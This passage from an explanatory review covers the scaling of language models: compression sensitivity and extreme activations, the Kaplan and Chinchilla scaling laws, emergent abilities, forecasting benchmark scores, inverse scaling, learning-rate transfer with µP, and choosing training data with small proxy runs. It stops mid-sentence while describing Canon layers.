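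- Training in the number format fp16 made models more sensitive than training in bf16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a wider range of magnitudes.

Before compression, the models performed about equally well, except for those trained with extreme dropout. Ahmadian and colleagues then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings. Compression changed its average score across eight tasks by less than 0.3 per cent. On three of those tasks, the average drop was 0.01 per cent, compared with about 42 per cent for OPT-66B.

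This is strong evidence that a large model need not be fragile under compression, but weaker evidence about what made OPT fragile. The researchers did not train a 52-billion-parameter model with the poor choices of weight decay and number format, and at 6 billion parameters those choices caused a drop of less than 2 per cent. OPT also differed in its data and architectural details, so these settings may explain only part of its 42 per cent drop.

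The two studies also measured different things. Dettmers and colleagues counted outlier features, while Ahmadian and colleagues mainly measured the damage from compression. When Ahmadian and colleagues tried the same count, the threshold of 6 was too high for every version of their model, and adjusted counts did not clearly predict which models would compress badly. A model can therefore have no outliers by the original test and still be relatively sensitive to compression.

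Size still matters in these experiments because it can determine whether the effect of a training setting is visible. A team that had trained only the 410-million-parameter models would have seen almost no damage and might have concluded that the settings made no difference. Superposition, by contrast, causes interference even with two dimensions, so a toy model could isolate the mechanism and provide a prediction to test at larger widths.

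### Causes of extreme activations

More recent research has focused on massive activations, which are extreme values in fixed dimensions at a few tokens, often the first in a text. Researchers disagree about how these relate to outlier features. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) treats the outliers in Dettmers and colleagues' study as the first massive activations found in large language models, while *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two as distinct. Extreme dimensions did not first appear at 6.7 billion parameters. A 2021 study, cited in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, had already found outlier dimensions in models on the scale of BERT, a Google model from 2018 with at most a few hundred million parameters.

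According to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), a leading explanation for extreme activations is that attention weights must add up to one. Even when no token is useful to a head, its weight has to go somewhere, and trained models often put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Massive activations tend to occur at attention sinks. In 2023, researchers reduced outliers by modifying attention so that a head could more easily contribute nothing.

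Other work points to different parts of the architecture. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer, and links this to the layer's weights and how it rescales its input. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues in which these activations developed during training along predictable paths that depended on the architecture. If architecture has this much influence, researchers who compare models by parameter count alone could easily mistake a difference in design for an effect of scale.

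The role of weight decay remains unclear. Ahmadian and colleagues found that more weight decay made models easier to compress, whereas the subtitle of *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the growth of massive activations as "weight-decay-driven". Both may be right, since the first result concerns the overall damage from compression and the second concerns extreme values at a few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also describes an experiment that suppressed massive activations while attention sinks remained, so attention sinks can occur without massive activations even though the two are closely linked.

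## Predicting large models from the trend across smaller ones

Liu and colleagues' formula relating loss to width is an example of a scaling law. A more general kind predicts loss from a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it trains on. Developers rely on it to choose a model's size before its only full training run.

Scaling laws have predicted the loss of some very large models well. But an influential early law led developers to build models several times too large for their training data, mainly because of how it treated very small models. Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss, and studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on how much harder.

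### A formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited training, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training. Researchers fit the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) to the runs they have.

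The research institute Epoch AI later refitted the formula to correct what it considered minor errors. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the new constants as E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658. The table applies them to two DeepMind models trained with similar amounts of computation.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited training | Predicted loss |
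|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, but its longer training more than makes up for that.

A formula like this is most useful if it holds far beyond the runs researchers fitted it to. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. König and colleagues report that DeepSeek later predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. They also cite several studies in which such laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

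More recently, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that forecasts from Hoffmann and colleagues' version of the formula got worse as the gap in computation between the fitted runs and the larger ones widened. But the formula is mainly meant to help developers choose between a larger model and longer training, and some errors do not affect that choice. For example, a wrong value of E shifts every forecast by the same amount.

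### Larger models or longer training

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had studied the same choice two years earlier in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly across this range. With plenty of data, doubling the parameter count cut the loss by about 5%.

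Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the computation available. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.50. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so any growth in computation that does not go into parameters goes into tokens. The table shows how much a developer with 1,000 times more computation should increase each under the two laws.

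| Law | Exponent | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 155 times more | 6.5 times more | 24 times fewer |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 32 times more | 32 times more | No change |

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data", and developers built accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher was larger but trained on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters but trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

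The best split under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula comes from replacing D with C / 6N, where C is the computation available, and finding the N that gives the lowest loss. At that point:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

It follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5 and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this and notes that the measured α and β are close to equal. With Epoch's constants, the two sides of the equation are 0.018 and 0.048 for Gopher, which had too little training for its size, and both are about 0.028 for Chinchilla.

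Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the exponent in two ways without the formula. In one, they found which model had the lowest loss at each point along a large set of training curves. In the other, they fixed nine budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. These methods gave 0.50 and 0.49, while the formula gave 0.46. All three implied that a model with Gopher's budget should have between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

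They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, using nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer and data mix. But later models that followed the new law also outperformed those that followed the old one, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues).

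Kaplan and colleagues noticed that if data grew as slowly as they recommended, their law for computation would eventually predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. Training Llama 3.1 405B later took more than 40 times that much computation, and models have kept improving since. The two laws probably conflicted because the recommended growth in data was too slow.

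### What went wrong with the small models

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, but in later experiments the schedule had little effect on the exponent. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so a loss they recorded early in a run was higher than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached.

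Pearce and Song attribute much of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, because this made models of different depths fall on the same trend. It hardly matters for a large model, but embeddings make up most of a very small one. Pearce and Song fitted a simple relation to the models in the Chinchilla study:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

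Here N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings. When N grows by a factor of 1,000, from 100,000 to 100 million, the total number of parameters grows by a factor of only 53. Counting only N therefore makes model size seem to grow much faster than it does, while the number of training tokens grows at the same rate under either count. As a result, it appears that a larger share of any extra computation should go to model size.

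To check this, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, using the range of model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. When they left embedding parameters out of the count, they got an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with Epoch's. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with embedding parameters counted and 0.74 without them.

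Porian and colleagues looked for further causes by reproducing the 2020 study and then correcting one thing at a time. They trained more than 900 models, with 5 to 901 million parameters. The last column of the table shows each trend extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget.

| Change to the method | Exponent | Best model size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.84 | 3 trillion |
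| Also count the output layer's computation | 0.71 | 787 billion |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 292 billion |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 183 billion |
| Constant learning rate, but optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.50 | 77 billion |

(The first exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted theirs for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update. Without the adjustment they had 0.88.)

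Ignoring the output layer, which produces the token probabilities, understates the computation by about 10 per cent in the larger of these models and about 90 per cent in the smallest.

Warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the best total training length for some small models. Those models had to keep training to finish it, so they seemed to need more data than they did. This made the data requirement appear to grow slowly with model size. Kaplan and colleagues also used the same batch size of about half a million tokens for every model, so small models that were the best size for their compute budget received only a few hundred updates.

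These corrections to warmup and optimizer settings lowered the loss of small models considerably but barely changed that of larger ones. The original settings had suited large models but not small ones, which skewed the trend. The resulting error was modest within the range of the experiments, but at Chinchilla's compute budget the recommended model was about 40 times too large.

The quality of the fit did not reveal the problem. R², which measures how closely a line follows the data and has a maximum of 1, was 0.999 for the first row of the table and 0.997 for the last. The stated margin of error can be just as misleading. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent from their formula, but Epoch got 0.51 when it refit the same formula. The range reflects how much the estimate changed when Hoffmann and colleagues resampled their runs, and resampling cannot reveal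 a mistake in the fitting procedure.

Outsiders often lack the details needed to find such mistakes. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling trends, 45 of which fitted power laws, and found that most left out information needed to reproduce their results.

Developers today often deliberately depart from Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on about 113 tokens per parameter.

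### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

A lower loss does not guarantee a better score on every task. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on 4 of MMLU's 57 subjects and on 4 of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. Kaplan and colleagues had also warned that smooth progress in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

Jason Wei and colleagues described many apparent changes of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Accuracy on tasks that test such an ability typically stays near zero or chance across several model sizes, then rises steeply.

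Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Probability that the whole answer is right |
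|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

A model in the first row has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Its successor in the second row is much better but would still score close to zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual.

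The reply also suggests forecasting such abilities by measuring partial or rare success in small models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts how OpenAI did this for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate from runs that used a thousandth of its computation. On a log scale, an improvement from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as one from 10 to 100 per cent, so small models can show progress that ordinary scores would miss. Performance on some individual problems still went against the overall trend.

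Changing the measure does not remove every jump, however. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which some abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent" under other measures. Two-hop reasoning may be another example, since only the largest of Allen-Zhu's models did clearly better than chance at it. An all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the right one. A program that is 95 per cent correct may be useless, so its developer needs to know when the whole program will work, even if the underlying progress is smooth.

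Differences between model families can also create a false threshold. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) tested 23 open models and reported that reasoning improves sharply above about 1.6 billion parameters. The largest model below that threshold was GPT-2 XL, from 2019. The models just above it were released in 2024, with newer data and, in some cases, post-training. The jump between the two groups could come from five years of better methods rather than an extra 100 million parameters. Hsiao and Dutta also fine-tuned six of the smallest models on worked examples. These models then did much better on four of six kinds of logical deduction, which shows that their size had not made those four impossible.

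### One training run per size

Chance can also produce a jump in performance between model sizes. A training run's seed is a number that sets its random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small transformers whose results on artificial tasks split into two groups. With some seeds the model learned to handle longer inputs, and with others it did not. Larger models succeeded more often, but a graph with one seed per size could show either a steady rise or a sudden one.

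Suppose a model scores 90 per cent if it learns a task and 10 per cent if it does not. The chance of learning is 10 per cent for a small model, 50 per cent for a medium one and 90 per cent for a large one. The average score over many seeds rises steadily with size, from 18 to 50 to 82 per cent. A researcher with one run per size would see only scores of 10 or 90 per cent. In one in ten such sets of three runs, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and the researcher might conclude that scale hurts performance.

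The graph-search experiments of Saparov and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Even a perfect forecast of the average across seeds could be wrong about the one frontier model that developers train. Loss is easier to predict partly because it usually varies much less between seeds than scores like these.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, found that benchmark scores are quite predictable under controlled conditions. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, mathematics and programming. In the main experiments, they kept the data mix the same and used 20 tokens per parameter. Their law predicts accuracy, Q, directly from computation, C:

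−log Q = A / C^α

The constants A and α differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if every tenfold increase in computation halves −log Q, accuracy rises from 6 per cent to 25, 50, 71 and then 84 per cent.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law that predicts accuracy directly to the smaller runs, then used it to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more computation. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. In a related comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while an older method that first predicts a loss and then converts it to accuracy had an average error of more than 4 points. Krajewski and colleagues think the errors from the older method's two steps compound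 each other.

The study also tested a more flexible curve with a bend in it, which had an average error of 2.5 points and beat the simple law on six of the 12 benchmarks. The results therefore do not establish which curve is right, and their predictions could diverge for models trained with much more computation. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 1,000 times as much computation as the largest run in the study.

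Lourie and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They re-examined 46 tasks from *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) and checked whether accuracy on each followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) improved predictably in this sense. On the other 28, scores were very noisy, had no trend, jumped, fell with scale or changed direction.

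Even the predictable trends could depend on seemingly unimportant details. Lourie and colleagues used a test of conversational questions to compare models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on code. They also compared results on ten tasks shared by two research groups. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy went up and down as models grew in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had trained different models and used different numbers of answer choices.

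The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks and, when fitting the law, left out any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes the flat stretch before an ability appears, where forecasting is hardest. They also kept the training recipe fixed. When they trained on C4 alone, the models did no better than chance at mathematics and programming, so the law for the original data mix would have been badly wrong. Gadre and colleagues had found a regular trend in error averaged over many tasks, but averaging hides irregularities in individual tasks that cancel each other out.

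The evidence therefore supports forecasts when the benchmark is familiar, the training recipe stays the same, small models already score above chance, and the increase in computation is modest. It gives much less support to forecasts about a new ability or a new recipe. Krajewski and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, or post-trained models. Three Claude Sonnet models had the same pretraining loss and scored differently only because of post-training, so a forecast based only on pretraining would not have predicted their improvement.

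*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) that multiple-choice tests have a further problem. The score depends on which option the model gives the highest probability, while the loss depends only on the probability of the correct text. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40 per cent and the strongest wrong option 30 per cent, while a larger model gives them 45 and 50 per cent. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct option but gets the question wrong.

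Because trends vary, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network, trained on the records of many open models to predict how accuracy would develop. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped law. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. But it was trained only on existing open models, so predicting the accuracy of a frontier model well beyond them would still be extrapolation.

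### Trends that reversed

On some tasks, larger models do worse, the opposite of the usual trend. Researchers announced the Inverse Scaling Prize in June 2022 to collect examples, according to LessWrong's *Scaling Laws* page. They chose 11 winning tasks, on which scores tended to fall as models grew, up to 280 billion parameters.

In one of the tasks, a model must end a famous saying with a different word from the usual one. In another, a familiar symbol is redefined, for example by setting π to 462, and the model must give the first digit of the new value. A small model may not have memorised the saying or the usual value of π well enough for them to interfere with its answer. A larger one has memorised them very well and is more likely to repeat them.

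Jason Wei and colleagues then gave the same tasks to Google's PaLM models, in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022). The largest, with 540 billion parameters, was trained with about five times as much computation as any model tested in the prize. Performance still fell with size on four of the 11 tasks, but it fell and then rose on six and improved throughout on one. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction on most of the tasks.

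Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distraction as well as the real question, and that medium-sized models are capable enough to follow the distraction, while the largest can recognise and ignore it. This explanation fits the flipped-label results for the same PaLM models, which differed only in size. However, the evidence for the recovery comes largely from a single 540-billion-parameter model. Adding a worked example or asking for a chain of thought also improved results, so part of the original decline came from the prompt.

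GPT-4 reversed the trend on another of the prize's tasks, hindsight neglect. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether the bet was a good decision given the odds. Earlier OpenAI models had become worse at this as they grew, because they increasingly judged the decision by whether the person had won. OpenAI's technical report shows that GPT-4 answered these questions almost perfectly. GPT-4 had different data and post-training as well as more computation, so its success does not show that size alone would have ended the decline.

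## Choosing architectures and training data with small runs

A developer choosing between two architectures or two sets of training data needs to predict only which would do better at full size, not what score it would get. This should be easier, because an error that affects both candidates equally doesn't change which one ranks higher. Small runs can still give the wrong ranking, often because the learning rate suits one candidate better than the other.

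Developers can now find a good learning rate on a narrow model and use it for a much wider one. Experiments with small models have also identified the better of two data sets about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly predicted several differences between architectures in models about 80 times larger. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

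Each value that a hidden layer computes is a weighted sum of n inputs, where n is the width:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Developers make the initial weights about 1/√n in size, which keeps y at about the same size for any width. A training step is different because it moves all the weights in directions that push y the same way. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η. If the inputs are about 1 in size, the changes add up instead of cancelling:

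change in y ≈ n × η

At the same learning rate, a layer that is twice as wide changes its output about twice as much in each step. If the model is wide enough, the steps become too large and training breaks down.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, measured this shift in a small image classifier. Widening it from 256 to 8,192 changed the best learning rate by roughly a factor of ten, and the narrow network's best setting worked very badly in the widest one. Their correction, called maximal update parametrization or µP, has a separate rule for each kind of parameter. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the learning rate falls in proportion to width:

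η_large = η_small × (n_small / n_large)

Suppose the best learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.004 at a width of 256, and a developer wants to train a model with a width of 4,096.

| Width | Learning rate for hidden layers | n × η |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.004 | 1.0 |
| 4,096 | 0.004, copied unchanged | 16.4 |
| 4,096 | 0.00025, adjusted by µP | 1.0 |

Lowering the whole model's learning rate by the same factor of sixteen would make the embeddings learn about sixteen times more slowly. A token's embedding comes from a lookup, not a sum over n inputs, so its values move by about η per step at any width and don't need the reduction. µP therefore keeps their learning rate unchanged, while reducing the output layer's learning rate and initial weights and rescaling the attention scores. In a transformer of width 8,192, µP gave a lower loss than ordinary settings did, even when those used the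 best single learning rate.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They tuned the settings on a 40-million-parameter model, then used them to train the large one. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. But they mistakenly used a different kind of attention in the rerun, and they trained the µP model in a more precise number format, so the better settings may explain only part of the gain.

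Their experiments with BERT give clearer evidence that the correction is necessary. When they copied settings from a 13-million-parameter model without µP, the larger models diverged during training. With µP, the copied settings gave a lower loss than the published ones.

Yang and colleagues found that settings generally carried over once the small model had a width of about 256, a depth of about 4 and enough training steps. The four-layer model trained on letter strings is much narrower, with a width of 32. Some settings, such as dropout and weight decay, depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so µP does not transfer them. Yang and colleagues also warned that the tuned settings might not suit different data, which matters for anyone who uses one learning rate to compare data sets.

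The theory behind µP is incomplete. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate converges as width grows, but only for deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear functions that real models use. For transformers, the evidence for µP is still largely experimental.

### Transfer across depth

Depth raises a similar problem, since every layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and a deeper model adds more of them. A common remedy is to shrink each layer's contribution:

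hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L^(−α) × Fₗ(hₗ)

Here L is the number of layers, hₗ is the vector entering layer l, and Fₗ is what that layer computes. Making a model sixteen times as deep shrinks each layer's contribution to a quarter of its size if α is 0.5, and to a sixteenth if α is 1.

Researchers have disagreed about the right value of α. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found that the best learning rate shifted with depth under ordinary settings, under µP and with α = 0.5. They recommend α = 1, which they use in a method called CompleteP. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also found that α = 1 allows transfer across depth, and extended the method to changes in batch size and training length. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that similar rules work with Muon, a newer optimizer.

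Other architectures seem to need different rules for adjusting the learning rate to depth. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a learning rate proportional to the −3/2 power of a model's effective depth, so a model four times as deep needs one-eighth the learning rate. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that correcting the learning rate for depth made transfer worse in a design that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. A developer can therefore be fairly confident about copying a learning rate to a wider model with µP, but should test the rule for depth on their own architecture and optimizer.

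Poor tuning can distort rankings because almost any new method looks good against a badly tuned baseline. Allen-Zhu cites a study in which Wen and colleagues tested new optimizers that were said to save 29 to 50 per cent of training compared with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Against a well-tuned AdamW, they saved at most 9 per cent in models with 1.2 billion parameters.

### How often small models pick the better data

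Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models to measure how often small runs identify the better training data. They used 25 data sets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. The data sets included well-known web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with stricter filtering or fewer repeated passages. Every fully trained model had 100 tokens of training text per parameter.

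Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 data sets in all 300 possible pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the data set that looked better in a small run also led to a higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion parameters. Runs with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better data set about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each of these runs uses about 2 per cent as much computation as a full one, because computation grows with the square of the model's size when tokens grow in proportion to parameters.

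This still leaves about 60 wrong choices among the 300 pairs. Some of them may matter little, because a mistake between two nearly equal data sets counts as much in this measure as a mistake between a good one and a bad one. Chance also makes close pairs hard to rank. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some data sets.

Magnusson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to results from several small model sizes in eight different ways, and none chose training data better than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same amount of computation. Their standard version first predicts loss and then converts it to accuracy, an approach that also did poorly in Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts, so better scaling laws might change the result.

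How well small models ranked the data sets depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models could rank them for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were little better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

Changing the measure helped on some benchmarks. A small model may rarely choose the correct answer but still give it a higher probability after training on better data. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets by these probabilities, they ordered more than 80 per cent of pairs correctly on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. They used 0.01 per cent of the computation of a full run, enough to train a model with only about 10 million parameters. This kind of improvement is expected if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about why abilities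 seem to appear suddenly.

### When the learning rate decides the ranking

For each model size, Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings with every data set. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong comparison, because once a developer has chosen a data set, another team usually tunes the training settings to suit it. The better dataset is therefore the one that gives the lower loss after tuning, which may not be the one that does better at a shared learning rate.

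They demonstrated the problem by training GPT-2 small, which has 125 million parameters, on the web dataset DCLM and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. At one common learning rate, the original data gave better validation loss and benchmark results, but at a slightly higher rate, the version with less repetition was better on both. Model size did not cause this reversal, since it was the same in every run.

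A single step of training shows how it can happen. The step changes the loss on the validation text by approximately:

Δloss ≈ −η(g_val · g) + (η² / 2)(gᵀHg)

The gradient g is the direction in which the loss on the training data rises fastest, and a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. The first term measures how well the direction of g agrees with that of g_val, the gradient of the loss on the validation text. The second term measures how much a long step overshoots, which depends on H, the curvature of the validation loss.

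Suppose data set A has an agreement of 3 and a curvature (gᵀHg) of 20, while data set B has an agreement of 2 and a curvature of 4. A more negative change is better.

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.029 | −0.020 | A |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.32 | B |

A points the model in a better direction but overshoots more when the steps are long. The second term depends on the square of the learning rate, so it nearly disappears when the learning rate is very low, and the ranking then depends only on how well the gradients agree. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual.

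They tested this on 23 data sets, using GPT-2 small to predict the ranking for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They tuned the larger model separately on each data set. At the usual learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the two rankings often disagreed badly. At 10⁻⁵, their rank correlation rose above 0.95, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two other small models also gave much better rankings at low learning rates. (These correlations are not comparable with the 80 per cent in *DataDecide*, which counts correct pairs and concerns larger models without separate tuning.)

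The one-step formula explains why rankings are more stable at low learning rates, but not why they should match the rankings after tuning. Wang and colleagues support the match with a proof about random-feature models, simple networks that train only their last layer. The proof assumes a wide enough network and long enough training, so the evidence for language models comes from the experiment.

A model trained at such a low learning rate learns little, and its ranking of data sets mostly reflects how closely each one resembles the validation text. In the main experiment, the validation text came from the Pile, a public text collection, and ten of the 23 data sets were mixtures of the Pile's own parts, which may have made the ranking unusually easy to predict. Low learning rates also improved the rankings on almost all the separate kinds of text and the five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues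 tried, so the method is not limited to the Pile. But if a developer validates on text unlike the model's intended use, the ranking could be stable and still measure the wrong quality.

These tests cover models with up to 1 billion parameters that see each text once. Developers who repeat their best data several times also have to imitate that repetition in their small runs.

### Predicting reasoning from models that cannot reason

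Ranking data for mathematics is harder still, because small models get so few problems right. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through its training. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, was noisy and drifted downwards, while larger models that trained on the same data improved steadily. Their method, rBridge, replaces the small model's accuracy with another measure:

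1. A frontier model writes out its reasoning for each question.
2. The small model reads this text, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each token.
3. They compute the loss on each token and give more weight to tokens that the frontier model was confident about.

The small model thus only has to predict the next token, as in pretraining, rather than solve a problem. Worked reasoning looks more like ordinary text than a benchmark's short reference answers do. Across five benchmarks, the small model's loss was about 75 per cent lower on the reasoning than on the reference answers. The weights are meant to reduce the influence of formatting and word choice.

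Koh and colleagues applied the method to the 25 data sets from *DataDecide*. Using models with fewer than 100 million parameters, they ranked 80.8 per cent of data-set pairs correctly for a target model with 1.2 billion. The other measures they tried needed at least 100 times as much computation to match the method's accuracy. The test covered only CommonsenseQA and ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions. They left out MATH500 because even the target model's scores were too noisy, so the 80.8 per cent result is little evidence of how well the method chooses data for mathematics.

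Koh and colleagues included mathematics and programming when they used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the performance of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The average error was about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and their measure on the small model predicted better than the accuracy of models 7 to 13 times its size. In this test the data stayed the same and only the amount of training changed, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. Small and large models both improve with more training, so some correlation between them is likely. Choosing between data sets is a different task, and they tested only one additional data set, at 7 billion parameters. The formula from the first data set also worked there, but one case is weak evidence for a method meant to choose among many data sets.

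### Canon layers

Small-scale comparisons of architectures can also be too insensitive to detect a real difference, so two designs with similar scores may not be equally good. Allen-Zhu investigated this problem using Canon layers, small components added to a model to mix information between neighbouring tokens.

An ordinary transformer uses attention even to fetch information from the previous word. A Canon layer does this directly by adding a weighted sum of the vectors at the current position and the three before it:

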